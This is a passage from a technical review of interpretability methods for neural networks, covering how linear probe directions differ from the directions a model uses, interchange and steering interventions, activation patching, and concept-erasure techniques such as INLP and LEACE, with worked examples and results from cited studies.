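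Both losses are mean squared errors, and the prediction losses are measured on the data used for fitting. The ridge rows use the penalty that gave the lowest intervention loss. In both models, the unpenalised probe has the lowest prediction loss but the highest intervention loss. In Llama its intervention loss is 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge probe reduces intervention loss by about nine-tenths as much as DAS does, although the researchers fitted it only to predict birth years and used interventions only to choose λ. Its angle to the DAS direction is 26°, which is small for a space of 4,096 dimensions, where two random directions are nearly always close to 90° apart.

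Testing on held-out data would have revealed a problem with the unpenalised probe in Llama, but not in the Mess3 model. On an 80/20 split in Llama, the unpenalised probe's loss rose from 0.05 on the training prompts to 0.38 on the test prompts, while the ridge probe's went from 0.27 to 0.28. In the Mess3 model, the unpenalised probe's loss on held-out sequences was 0.00043, less than a tenth of the ridge probe's 0.0049, but editing along the unpenalised probe's directions still had almost no effect on the output. Good prediction on new data therefore doesn't show that one can edit the model along a probe's weight vector.

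Emneby and colleagues also computed each component's covariance with birth year in Llama, on prompts they had not used to find the components. Of the 4,096 covariances, 3,976 were within three standard errors of zero. About 11 would fall outside that range by chance, so roughly a hundred components have a reliable relationship with birth year, and the unpenalised probe spreads much of its weight over the rest. Interchanging those components one at a time barely changed the output. A combination of them might have a larger effect, so the researchers ran DAS within the span of the 100 components that the probe weights most heavily, but it found no effective direction there either.

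Favoring high-variance directions does not fully explain why the ridge probe works. The largest component in Llama has a variance of 25,570, but the best ridge probe gives it little weight. As λ grows, prediction on the training data steadily worsens, while the intervention loss first falls and then rises.

This workshop paper covers only one attribute in one language model, and one toy network. Its theory applies to continuous targets, while most probes in practice are classifiers. Emneby and colleagues mostly fitted and tested on the same data. They also chose λ by the same loss that they report, although the selection effect should be small with about a dozen candidates. The edits are far from precise, since a loss of 7.1 corresponds to a typical error of 2.7 decades, compared with 3.7 with no edit. Emneby and colleagues prove that unpenalised probes are prone to a particular failure,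 but they observed ridge probes finding directions the model uses in just two cases.

### Filter or pattern

The paper compares three ways of finding a direction, but none of them gives the pattern. Every edit along a probe moves the activation along a filter, which is the right vector for reading a feature but generally the wrong one for writing it. The paper does not establish how much of the result comes from this and how much from noise in the weights, so the following answer is inferred from the published numbers.

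In the Mess3 model, a single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounts for 91.5 per cent of the unpenalised filter's squared weight. Sampling noise cannot be the cause, because the main analysis uses every possible sequence of up to eight tokens, and the filter is exactly right for that population. The component probably comes from layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates from every vector and so leaves one direction with no variation except rounding error. A chance correlation of one in a million between the feature and that rounding error would give the component a weight of about 1,000 times σ_f, while raising R² by only one in a trillion. Dropping components at rounding level before the fit would show how much of the toy result depends on them.

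The smallest edit that changes the probe's prediction of a single feature by δ has length δ/|w|, so a filter with very large weights needs only a tiny edit. In Llama, an interchange moves the activation along v by the natural difference between two people's activations in that direction. Based on the variances in the table, this difference is typically 13 times smaller for the unpenalised direction than for the ridge direction. Later layers may fail to respond partly because the edit is so small.

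The pattern from the same data would point along the covariances, the direction that ridge regression approaches as λ grows. For Mess3, the angle between the ridge plane and the DAS plane does not increase as λ grows past its best value, which suggests that the pattern would have worked about as well. The intervention loss does rise for large λ, but this may be due to overshooting rather than a worse direction, because a heavy penalty shrinks the weights and the method makes larger edits to compensate.

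In Llama, by contrast, the direction itself moves away from DAS when λ is too large. The noise formula may explain why. The largest component has a standard deviation of 160, so its chance covariance with birth year in 8,000 prompts is about 160/√8,000, or 1.8, which exceeds the real signal's covariance of 1 in the worked example. Noise therefore builds up in the highest-variance components of the pattern, while in the filter it builds up in the lowest-variance ones. A moderate penalty suppresses both. A difference of means would have the same problem as the pattern, and using more prompts or including the nuisance variables in the regression would reduce it.

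An interchange along a single direction also uses the same vector, v, to measure the difference between the two people and to set the direction of the edit. The best single vector for both purposes may be a compromise between filter and pattern. A more direct test would measure the difference with a ridge filter and write it along the pattern. Until someone runs that test, the result is strong evidence against editing along unpenalised weights, but it does not rule out that the model uses the information those weights extract.

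For a probe that only has to read the feature, held-out error is the right criterion for choosing λ, with whole groups left out. When the direction is meant to have an effect, Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing λ by intervention loss. The prompts used to choose λ should be separate from those used to report the effect. Published values of λ do not transfer between studies. For example, multiplying all activations by 10 requires a λ 100 times as large for the same fit. Reporting λ/n next to the variances of the principal components is more useful, because it shows which components the penalty has suppressed.

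## Testing whether the model uses a fitted direction

A regression uses only the labels and the activations at one layer, so it can't show whether later layers use the direction it finds. Suppose two networks share their first 12 layers and differ after that. Every prompt produces the same layer 12 activation in both, so a regression at that layer finds the same pattern, filter and R². But the direction may affect the later layers of only one network. More data or a better fitting method can't reveal this difference, because it lies in weights that come after the recorded activations.

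Recording the outputs as well does not always show whether the model uses a fitted direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a tiny network that turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs the third plus twice the second, which always equals x. The first and third values both predict the output perfectly, but of the two, only the third affects it. Finding this out without inspecting the weights requires changing one value while holding the others fixed and checking whether the output changes.

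### The size of effect to expect

An intervention is more informative if the researcher has predicted how much the output should change. Suppose that the later layers respond roughly linearly to small changes, and let g be the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. A small edit e to the activation then changes the output by about gᵀe.

In the example a = (f + n, n), the pattern is (1, 0) and the filter is (1, −1). Raising f by one unit along the pattern adds (1, 0). Along the filter w, the shortest edit that raises the probe's prediction by one unit is w/|w|², or (0.5, −0.5). The effect on the output depends on what the model reads:

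| What the model reads | g | True effect of one unit of f | Edit along the pattern | Edit along the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second coordinate | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| First minus second | (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A model that reads only the second coordinate does not use f, but the filter edit still changes its output by −0.5. A researcher who checked only for some effect would wrongly conclude that the model uses f. In the first row, the filter edit produces half the true effect. It gives the correct effect only when the model combines the coordinates in the same way as the filter. The pattern edit gives the correct effect in all three rows, as long as f is not confounded with n in the data.

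### Interchange along the direction

The interchange intervention takes its edit from a second prompt:

1. Choose pairs of prompts, a base and a source, that differ in the feature and in as little else as possible. Use prompts that played no part in fitting the direction or choosing the layer.
2. Run the source and save its coordinate along the unit direction v at the chosen layer and token.
3. Run the base up to the same point, give it the source's coordinate along v, leave the rest of its activation alone, and run the remaining layers.
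4. Record how far the output has moved towards the one that the source's feature value implies.

For a task with two possible answers, the usual output is the difference between their logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. Makelov and colleagues report the fraction of this difference that the edit removes:

1 − (logit difference after the edit) / (logit difference before it)

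A value of 0 means the edit has not changed the average logit difference, 100 per cent means the two answers have equal logits on average, and anything above 100 per cent means the source's answer has the higher logit on average. The share of reversed answers is a coarser measure, because an edit could halve the logit difference on every prompt without reversing any answers.

Let Δ be the source's activation minus the base's. Replacing the whole activation changes the output by gᵀΔ in the linear approximation, while the interchange changes it by

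(gᵀv)(vᵀΔ)

If the two prompts differ only in the feature, and the feature affects the activation linearly, the difference Δ between their activations is a multiple of the pattern. An interchange along the pattern should then have the same effect as replacing the whole activation, so whole-activation patching is the natural benchmark. If replacing the whole activation also has no effect, the test can't show whether the model uses the direction. The model may, for instance, already have copied the feature to another token.

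Prompts that also differ in other respects cause a problem. In the two-coordinate example, an interchange along the pattern transfers the difference in f + n, so it carries over part of the nuisance variable. An interchange along the filter measures the difference in f correctly, but writes it as a multiple of (0.5, −0.5), with the false positive described above. One can instead measure with the filter and write along the pattern, by adding

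p · wᵀΔ / (wᵀp)

to the base activation. In the example this changes the first coordinate by the difference in f alone, whatever the two values of n are.

### Patching in the fitted activation

A forward regression also predicts a complete activation for each value of the features, which is the mean activation plus the fitted change. The second test replaces the whole activation with the prediction for a new value and runs the remaining layers. Unlike an interchange, which keeps everything else in the base activation, this edit discards whatever the regression left out, so it tests whether the fitted features are enough for the model to produce the right output.

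The effect of the fit is best reported as a share of the effect of the source's true activation. Comparing the fit with others that have the same number of columns but a different form shows whether the chosen features matter. A fit to shuffled labels shows what the procedure achieves when there is no relationship to find.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, applied this test to three language models with six to eight billion parameters. The task was to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Most of the analysis concerns GPT-J, which got 80.5 per cent of the 10,000 possible sums right. They regressed the activation at the first number's token on the number a itself and on

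cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

They call this combination of one line and four circles a generalised helix. Three of the circles have periods of 2, 5 and 10, which stood out in a Fourier analysis of the activations for the numbers 0 to 360. They gave the fourth circle a period of 100, partly because people write numbers in base 10.

The regression has only 100 distinct activations to fit, because the text before the first number never changes and attention reaches only backwards. The sine column for T = 2 is zero at every whole number, so only eight of the nine columns are useful. By the shuffling formula, eight random columns would account for 8/99 of the variance, about 8 per cent.

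The patching test used 100 pairs of sums such as a + b and a′ + b. For each pair, the model ran on a′ + b with the activation at a′ replaced by the fitted activation for a. The test measured how much this raised the logit of the answer to a + b, averaged over the pairs. The table gives the average rise at the best layer for each method.

| Task | True activation | Helix | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
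|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x, given x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix reproduces 86 per cent of the effect of the true activation, compared with 74 per cent for the principal components and 37 per cent for a polynomial with powers of a up to the ninth. The principal components are a demanding baseline because they retain part of the true activation, whereas the helix is computed only from the number. The polynomial's poor result shows that not every smooth function with nine columns works as well as the helix.

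Two further checks make overfitting unlikely. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect, and a helix fitted to 80 per cent of the numbers still did better than the principal components when patched in for the other 20 per cent. The random-order result also answers the objection that the measure, which tracks the logit of one answer, would rise if an edit made every number more likely.

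The evidence is weaker for other tasks. On division, multiplication and the equation, the principal components do better than the helix, so the activation must contain useful information that the helix doesn't capture. Kantamneni and Tegmark draw the same conclusion and limit their firm claim to addition.

They also fitted activations at the last token, where the model produces its answer. At some layers, a helix in the sum a + b did better than 27 principal components. The helix worked less well in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. They propose that the model adds by rotating the helices like the hands of a clock, but they could not isolate the step that performs the rotation.

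One of their side experiments shows that a high R² doesn't guarantee that a fitted line is precise enough for addition. They fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of 0 to 99 with an R² of 0.997, and added numbers by adding their positions on the line. For sums below 100, the number nearest the resulting position was the right answer less than 20 per cent of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80 per cent of the time. The numbers 0 to 99 have a standard deviation of about 29, so an R² of 0.997 leaves a typical error of 1.6, which is too large to tell neighbouring numbers apart.

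### Steering by a set amount

Steering adds a chosen multiple of the direction to the activation and needs no source prompt. If a pattern p is in units of activation per unit of feature, adding δp should make the model behave as if the feature had risen by δ. For example, if p describes birth years, adding 10p should move the model's answer ten years later. A researcher can plot the output against many values of δ. If the edited site carries the whole effect, the slope should match the slope of output against feature on unedited prompts, but it should be smaller if the model also gets the feature from elsewhere.

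Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, steered models along directions for birth year, death year, population, elevation, longitude and latitude. They found the directions by partial least squares, which builds its components one at a time. With a single target, the first component's direction is the one whose coordinate has the greatest covariance with the target. This is the direction of the covariance vector c, and so of the pattern. The method then subtracts from the activations whatever that coordinate predicts, and looks for the greatest covariance in what remains. Using every available component gives the same predictions as least squares, so the number of components moves the fit from pattern to filter, much as the penalty does in ridge regression. (Standardising the coordinates first changes the directions.)

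For each property, they took 1,000 well-known people or places and saved the activation at the last token of each name, from a layer about a third of the way through the model. The target was the model's own answer rather than the true value, because the model has some facts wrong. In Llama 2 13B, seven components predicted birth year with an R² of 0.91. R² was at least 0.79 for every property except elevation, where it was 0.43.

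They then moved the activations of 100 new names along one component at a time, in 80 steps covering the range of coordinates in the training data. Later layers can partly undo an edit, so they applied it at five neighbouring layers and up to four tokens. They measured the effect by Spearman's rank correlation between the size of the edit and the model's answer. The correlation is 1 if the answer always rises as the edit grows.

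Without an edit, the model output 1902 as Karl Popper's birth year. Moving along the fifth component changed the answer smoothly from 1880 to 2012, with a correlation of 0.98. The first component, which was the most predictive, had a correlation of 0.91, and some edits along it produced the year 1619. The sixth component had a correlation of only 0.39. How much a component helped prediction was therefore a poor guide to how well it worked for editing.

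The same mismatch appears across properties. Elevation had by far the lowest R² but an average correlation of 0.88 under editing, while longitude was much easier to predict but reached only 0.55. Longitude is especially difficult because it jumps from 180° to −180°.

Rank correlation measures how consistently the answers rise or fall with the edits, but not by how much. For the German town of Zittau, edits along the first population component had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the model's answers. The original answer was 40,000, and the edited answers ranged from 12,000 to 7.5 billion, roughly the population of the Earth. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the answers may be skewed toward numbers that are common in the training text. A result like this supports the claim that the direction influences the answer, but not that a step of a given size along it represents a fixed number of people.

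Heinzerling and Inui's most useful control was to ask about properties they had not meant to change. In Llama 2 13B, the average correlation was 0.85 for the targeted property and 0.58 for the others. (The low individual values for longitude and population are hard to reconcile with an average of 0.85.) In Llama 2 7B, the averages were 0.65 and 0.53. Some side effects are legitimate. Someone born later will usually die later, for example, and edits to birth year changed death year with a correlation of 0.68. But the side effects were so widespread that Heinzerling and Inui suspect the smaller model uses a shared direction for "small" and "large", which it converts into years or metres depending on the question.

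### Controls for all three tests

An effect is hard to judge without knowing what an arbitrary edit would do, so researchers often compare their direction with uniformly sampled random ones. In an interchange, however, the size of the edit depends on how much the activations vary along the direction. If a random direction has far more or less variance than the fitted one, the comparison partly measures edit size.

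In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) use a stricter control. They draw 30 random pairs of activations from ordinary web text, average the differences within pairs, and scale the result to length one. The resulting direction reflects the covariance of the activations but corresponds to no concept. Refitting a forward regression on shuffled labels also produces such a direction, because the chance entries in the pattern are largest along the components with the most variance. A researcher can generate many of these directions and keep those along which the activations vary about as much as they do along the fitted direction. For steering, all the edits should also have the same length.

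A few random directions are not enough for comparison, because in the same experiments the most responsive directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive on one measure. It is better to report where the fitted direction falls among a hundred or more random ones.

The size of the edit also matters because a small edit that has no effect is only weak evidence that the model ignores a direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated activations at an early layer towards a chosen direction, keeping their length constant, and measured the change near the end of the model. In all six models, small rotations had little effect and larger ones had much more. Researchers should therefore repeat the test with larger edits, up to the largest differences that occur between real prompts.

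They also had to move slightly further along an equal mixture of two concept directions than along either direction alone to produce the same response. Their fitted curve has an exponent of about 2.3, where 2 would mean no difference. For two equally sensitive directions, that is about 5 per cent further. A slightly impure direction should therefore still have an effect, so a positive result doesn't show that the direction is pure.

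Finally, an edit can change the answer by damaging the model. For short answers, the simplest check is to measure the share that still have the required form. For free text, one can measure how much the edit raises the model's prediction error on unrelated passages. Answers to questions unrelated to the feature should stay the same.

### When decodability and causal effect differ

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used both probes and patching on a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, CLS, collects information from the patches, and the model computes its answer from that token. They fine-tuned the 12-layer model to count between one and ten black shapes, and it reached 100 per cent accuracy. They then patched whole tokens between images with different numbers of shapes, and trained linear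 classifier probes to predict the count from single tokens.

In the middle layers, probes on the shapes' tokens predicted the count poorly. But when the shape's token in a one-shape image was replaced (patched) with the same shape's token from a two-shape image, the model answered "two". In the last layers, probes on the shapes' tokens were over 90 per cent accurate, but patching those tokens had no effect. A probe could read the count from the CLS token by the middle layers, but patching CLS changed the answer only in layers near the end.

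| Token | Layers | Probe accuracy for the count | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Middle | Low | Changes the answer |
| Shape | Final | Over 90% | None |
| CLS | Middle | About 90% | None |
| CLS | Final | High | Changes the answer |

Part of this result follows from the architecture. After the last attention block, information can't move from the shape tokens to CLS, so those tokens can't affect the answer, no matter how well the count can be decoded from them. In the middle layers, CLS still receives information from the shapes, which may override a patch. Huang and Chang tentatively offer the same explanation.

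The claim that the middle-layer shape tokens are causal but weakly decodable needs more caution. The probes had 750 training images and 768 coordinates, so a better probe might have decoded more. Patching also did not transfer an exact count. When the source image had four shapes, patching in one shape's token changed the answer from one to two, not four. Because the patches replaced whole tokens, the effect need not come from a single direction or from any linear code for the count.

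In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for a mismatch within a single layer of a language model. They computed the general truth direction t_G of Bürger and colleagues at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using prompts that told the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They call this direction a probe, but it is the pattern of a forward regression. They then split the activation into the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder.

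They ranked the features by the inner product of each feature's decoder vector with t_G, and separately by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False" with respect to the feature's strength. Only 2 features were in the top 16 of both rankings, but that is far more than the 0.02 expected by chance. They then removed groups of features from the activation and counted how many answers changed.

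Removing 16 features near the top of both rankings changed 13 per cent of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27 per cent. Removing features that ranked highly only for alignment with t_G changed 6 per cent, and removing random features changed 1 per cent. Every answer was still "True" or "False", so the edits had not broken the model. The features aligned only with t_G changed fewer answers than the shared features but shifted the probe's reading more, by a relative 0.24 compared with 0.05.

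The gap was smaller when the researchers chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. The shared features then changed 12.2 per cent of the answers and the probe-only features 8.5 per cent, which is a fairer estimate of the difference than 27 against 6 per cent. The comparison also favours the shared features somewhat, because the researchers chose them partly for their influence on the output. This cannot fully explain the difference, since the features with the largest gradients changed only 5.4 per cent of the answers.

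The alignment ranking fails partly because it ignores how strongly a feature is active. A feature contributes its strength times its inner product with t_G, so a perfectly aligned feature that is never active contributes nothing. When Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, a set of 16 features changed 17.6 per cent of the answers. Removing t_G itself changed 18.1 per cent, so the direction does affect the model's answers, even though geometric alignment is a poor way to decide which of its parts matter.

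In one test on 800 statements, removing the features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. But the model had originally answered "True" 710 times, so the edit reversed 12 per cent of the "True" answers and 4 per cent of the "False" ones, a smaller imbalance than in the raw counts. Accuracy fell from 40.3 to 33.0 per cent, which implies that about 74 of the 90 changes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The edit made the model follow the deceptive instruction slightly more often and did not make it more honest.

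### Pathways the model does not normally use

The tiny network from the start of the section also shows how an interchange can mislead. Its hidden values are (x, 0, x), and its output weights are (0, 2, 1). With a base of x = 1, a source of x = 5, and the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the hidden values of the two runs differ by (4, 0, 4), so the interchange adds (2, 2, 0) to the base. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, as it would if the network stored x along v.

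On ordinary inputs, however, neither half of v affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first value disconnected, because it varies with x but isn't connected to the output. The second is connected but always zero, so they call it dormant. The interchange uses the variation in the first value to set the second. In the formula (gᵀv)(vᵀΔ), the variation vᵀΔ comes from the disconnected direction, and the influence on the output, gᵀv, comes from the dormant one.

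The formula also gives the largest effect that such a combination can have on a pair of prompts. It occurs when v lies halfway between g and Δ, and equals

(|g||Δ| + gᵀΔ) / 2

The effect of the best single direction is at least as large as gᵀΔ, the effect of replacing the whole activation, and stays positive even when gᵀΔ is zero. If the cosine between g and Δ is 0.1, the best single direction has 5.5 times the effect of the full replacement. A method that searches for the direction with the greatest effect may therefore greatly overstate the role of the activation. The search usually has to find one direction that works for many pairs, which limits the exaggeration.

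Makelov and colleagues found a real example in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to. The right answer is the name that occurs only once. Earlier work had shown that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues looked for this position signal in that MLP's hidden activations and in the residual stream, using Distributed Alignment Search, which optimises a direction for its effect on the output.

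| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Optimised MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Optimised residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching along the MLP direction removes almost half of the logit difference, although patching the entire MLP activation slightly helps the model give its original answer. A matrix in this MLP maps 3,072 hidden values to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 of the hidden dimensions are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on anything that follows. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, most of the effect disappeared, as their argument implies.

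They consider the residual stream less prone to the problem. Every later layer takes its input from the residual stream, so a direction there is disconnected only if all of those layers ignore it. Further experiments on the attention heads that use the position signal supported the direction they found.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed Distributed Alignment Search, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations normally vary along some directions that the next matrix ignores, so even a good direction will usually have a disconnected part. A test that penalises such parts can therefore reject correct explanations.

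Their example is the third hidden value in the tiny network, which everyone agrees carries x. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that an interchange using the remainder retains only 20 per cent of the effect, so the test would classify the correct direction as an illusion.

This figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. An interchange along the subspace spanned by the remainder uses a unit vector, so the edit is 0.8 times (0, 2, 1), which raises the output by 4 and retains the whole effect. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes this version of the test, because its remainder points the same way. With only one output, neither version of the test can distinguish the two directions, so Wu and colleagues are right that the test is unreliable in this network, though their calculation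 does not quite show why.

They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP direction reversed at most 4.2 per cent of the answers, while the model does the task correctly 91.6 per cent of the time, and their own studies often reach about 85 per cent. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single component can matter without reversing answers, since three components that each remove half of the logit difference would together reverse them.

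The remaining disagreement is about what counts as the model's own mechanism. One can describe the tiny network as computing x − x + x, where two copies cancel and the third reaches the output. Under this description, an interchange along (1, 1, 0) reveals a real part of the computation. Makelov and colleagues accept that a rotation of the hidden values makes the two descriptions equivalent in this network. But they find it implausible that almost every MLP between two communicating parts of a language model contains such a cancelling pair. They also point out that a similar rotation in a language model would have to mix the activations of different components.

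A later paper, *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), compares learned interchanges with patching the whole activation at the same site. It reports that even the residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues had validated has a larger effect than the full patch, at 140.7 against 123.6 per cent. The size of an optimised effect therefore doesn't measure how much the site contributes on ordinary inputs. The excess doesn't prove that the direction is spurious, because other parts of the activation may work against it when the whole activation is patched. Checking that the edit is not unusually large doesn't help either, because an interchange along one direction never moves the activation further than the full patch does.

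Directions from a regression are less exposed to this problem, because the fit does not use g. A dormant direction has no covariance with the feature, so the pattern and a ridge filter both give it no weight. In the tiny network, both point along (1, 0, 1), the line on which all the natural activations lie. The danger remains for an unpenalised filter, which can put large weights on coordinates that barely vary, and for any regression direction that a researcher has selected from many by its effect on the output. Optimisation may also account for some of the lead that Tigges and colleagues' optimised sentiment direction had over their probe's direction.

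### When the intervention fails its own check

A null result is informative only if the same intervention has an effect where one is expected. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) planned for this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. They studied Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, as it reasoned in writing about puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before the model mentioned a wrong candidate, a probe predicted that candidate with 96.6 per cent accuracy, but a probe for the final answer was only 22.1 per cent accurate, close to the chance level of 18.6 per cent. They wanted to know whether either signal had a causal role.

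The researchers steered the layer 20 activation along the gradient of the probe's preference for a chosen candidate, using an edit 0.4 times as long as the activation. Before looking at the effects within the reasoning, they required the edit to pass a test at the point where the model writes its answer. An edit that really inserted another candidate should change the answer there almost by definition, but this one changed none of 400 answers. The code was working, since the same kind of edit changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases elsewhere.

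The check failed, so by the rule Han and colleagues had set in advance, the experiment was uninterpretable. Without the check, they could have reported that steering towards another candidate doesn't change the answer, and taken this as evidence that the model doesn't use the decoded signal. The check may have failed because the direction, the length of the edit or the layer was wrong. The direction is an obvious possible cause, because the gradient of a linear probe is its filter. Han and colleagues also mention that the probe may have missed part of the relevant subspace, or that the edit may have produced activations that never occur naturally.

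In an exploratory follow-up test, they replaced the whole activation before one candidate's name with the activation before another's. The model then named the second candidate in 70.0 per cent of cases. In the controls, the rate was 8.6 per cent with an activation from a random position in the same text and 0.3 per cent with noise of matched size. When the replacement activation came from another mention of the original candidate, the model still named that candidate 98.2 per cent of the time.

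Han and colleagues acknowledge that this success is weaker evidence than it looks from the numbers, because the activation just before a name must contain whatever the model needs to write it. The final answer changed in 0.5 per cent of swapped runs and 0.3 per cent of untouched runs. The researchers had not decided beforehand how small a difference would count as no effect, so they do not conclude that the swap leaves the final answer unaffected.

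## Removing a fitted direction

Researchers use interchange and steering to test whether the output follows when they give a feature a new value, and ablation to test whether the model can still do its task without the feature's variation. Regression alone can't show whether the model can do so. The result of an ablation depends on how the researcher removes the direction, because removing too little leaves the feature readable and removing too much damages other features.

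### Zeroing a direction and fixing it at its mean

The simplest ablation sets the coordinate along a unit direction u to zero:

a′ = a − u(uᵀa)

This is an orthogonal projection, which moves each activation to the nearest point at right angles to u. Mean ablation instead sets the coordinate to its average over a dataset with mean activation μ:

a′ = a − u(uᵀa − uᵀμ)

Zero ablation and mean ablation give results that differ only by the constant vector u(uᵀμ), so a linear probe that can refit its intercept does equally well on both. The model's weights are fixed, so it can't adjust for the shift. If the coordinate has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 1, zeroing it moves every activation about 50 standard deviations away from the values that later layers normally receive. The model might then fail even if it doesn't use the coordinate's variation between prompts. Mean ablation avoids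 this problem and is usually the better choice.

### Removals in the two-coordinate example

In the example a = (f + n, n), f and n are independent with variance 1, the pattern is (1, 0), and the filter is (1, −1). The table compares the two orthogonal projections with a third removal method, LEACE, whose formula follows.

| Removal | Activation afterwards | R² for predicting f | Mean squared change |
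|---|---|---|---|
| None | (f + n, n) | 1 | 0 |
| Project out the filter | (n + f/2, n + f/2) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Project out the pattern | (0, n) | 0 | 2 |
| LEACE | (n, n) | 0 | 1 |

Projecting out the filter disables the original probe, but a new probe can still predict f with an R² of 0.2. The projection also adds f/2 to the second coordinate, so a component that reads only that coordinate now receives n + f/2 instead of n.

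Projecting out the pattern removes f completely, but it also removes the n in the first coordinate. A component that uses that coordinate to estimate n now gets zero, and a researcher could mistake the resulting errors for evidence that the model uses f. LEACE subtracts only f and leaves (n, n), the activation the model would have had with f = 0.

### Repeated removal of probe directions

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, dealt with the leftover information by repeating the projection. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), fits a linear probe, projects out its weight vector, fits a new probe to the result, and continues until no probe beats guessing. With ŵₖ for the unit weight vector found in round k, the complete removal after K rounds is

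a′ = (I − ŵ_Kŵ_Kᵀ) … (I − ŵ₁ŵ₁ᵀ)a

They used classifiers but note that the same procedure works for linear regression. A classifier for several categories has one weight vector per category, so each round can remove several directions.

In the two-coordinate example, the first round of INLP leaves both coordinates equal to n + f/2. The only remaining variation lies along (1, 1), so the second round removes that direction and leaves (0, 0), erasing n as well as f.

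Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on word embeddings, removing the distinction between words with male and female associations. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 49.3 per cent after 35 rounds. A network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0 per cent, which shows that much of the information survived in a nonlinear form.

A single projection can be enough to hide a concept from linear classifiers if it uses the right direction. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) projected out the difference between the class means, which is the pattern. One projection hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less. INLP scored better on one test of biased word associations.

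### When no linear reader can succeed

A linear removal is complete when no linear function of the activation predicts the feature better than a constant does. Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that this holds if and only if every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with the feature.

For a numerical feature and squared error, the proof takes a few lines. Let the activations and the feature be centred. As in the backward regression, a reader with weights v has an average squared error of

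var(f) − 2vᵀc + vᵀΣv

where c is the covariance between activation and feature, and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. If c is zero, the middle term vanishes. The last term is never negative, so no choice of v beats v = 0, which predicts the mean every time. If c is not zero, the weights v = εc change the error by −2ε|c|² + ε²cᵀΣc, which is negative for a small enough positive ε. Some linear reader then beats the constant.

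When the feature is categorical, zero covariance with the indicator columns means that all categories have the same mean activation. The theorem then covers every convex loss, including those of logistic regression and support vector machines. Replacing a linear reader's outputs within each category by their average never raises a convex loss. Because the category means are equal, those averages are the same for every category, so a constant prediction does at least as well as the reader.

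Many edits satisfy the condition, including projecting out the pattern. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the affine edit (a linear map plus a constant) that satisfies it with the smallest mean squared change:

a′ = a − Σ^½ Π Σ^−½ (a − μ)

The factor Σ^−½ rescales the activations to have equal variance in every direction. Π projects onto the rescaled covariance vector, Σ^−½c, and Σ^½ undoes the rescaling. With a single feature, the formula reduces to

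a′ = a − p · wᵀ(a − μ) / (wᵀp)

where p is the pattern and w the unpenalised filter. LEACE therefore measures the feature with the filter and subtracts it along the pattern, the same combination as the two-vector interchange described earlier. Because the two vectors differ, the edit is generally an oblique projection and not an orthogonal one. Belrose and colleagues illustrate the advantage with the two-coordinate example itself, with the coordinates swapped.

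Researchers can apply LEACE to unlabelled prompts once they have fitted it. If they know the label of every prompt, they can make a smaller edit,

a′ = a − p(f − mean of f)

which leaves the residual of the forward regression. The unlabelled version has to rely on the filter's estimate of f, and its mean squared change is larger by a factor of 1/R², where R² is that of the backward regression. In the two-coordinate example R² is 1 and the two edits are identical. For a feature with an R² of 0.1, the unlabelled edit has a mean squared change ten times as large, and most of what it subtracts is unrelated variation that happens to lie along the filter.

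### Limits of the guarantee

For numerical features, the theorem covers only squared error. It also doesn't rule out recovering the feature with a nonlinear function, and a transformer's later layers are nonlinear.

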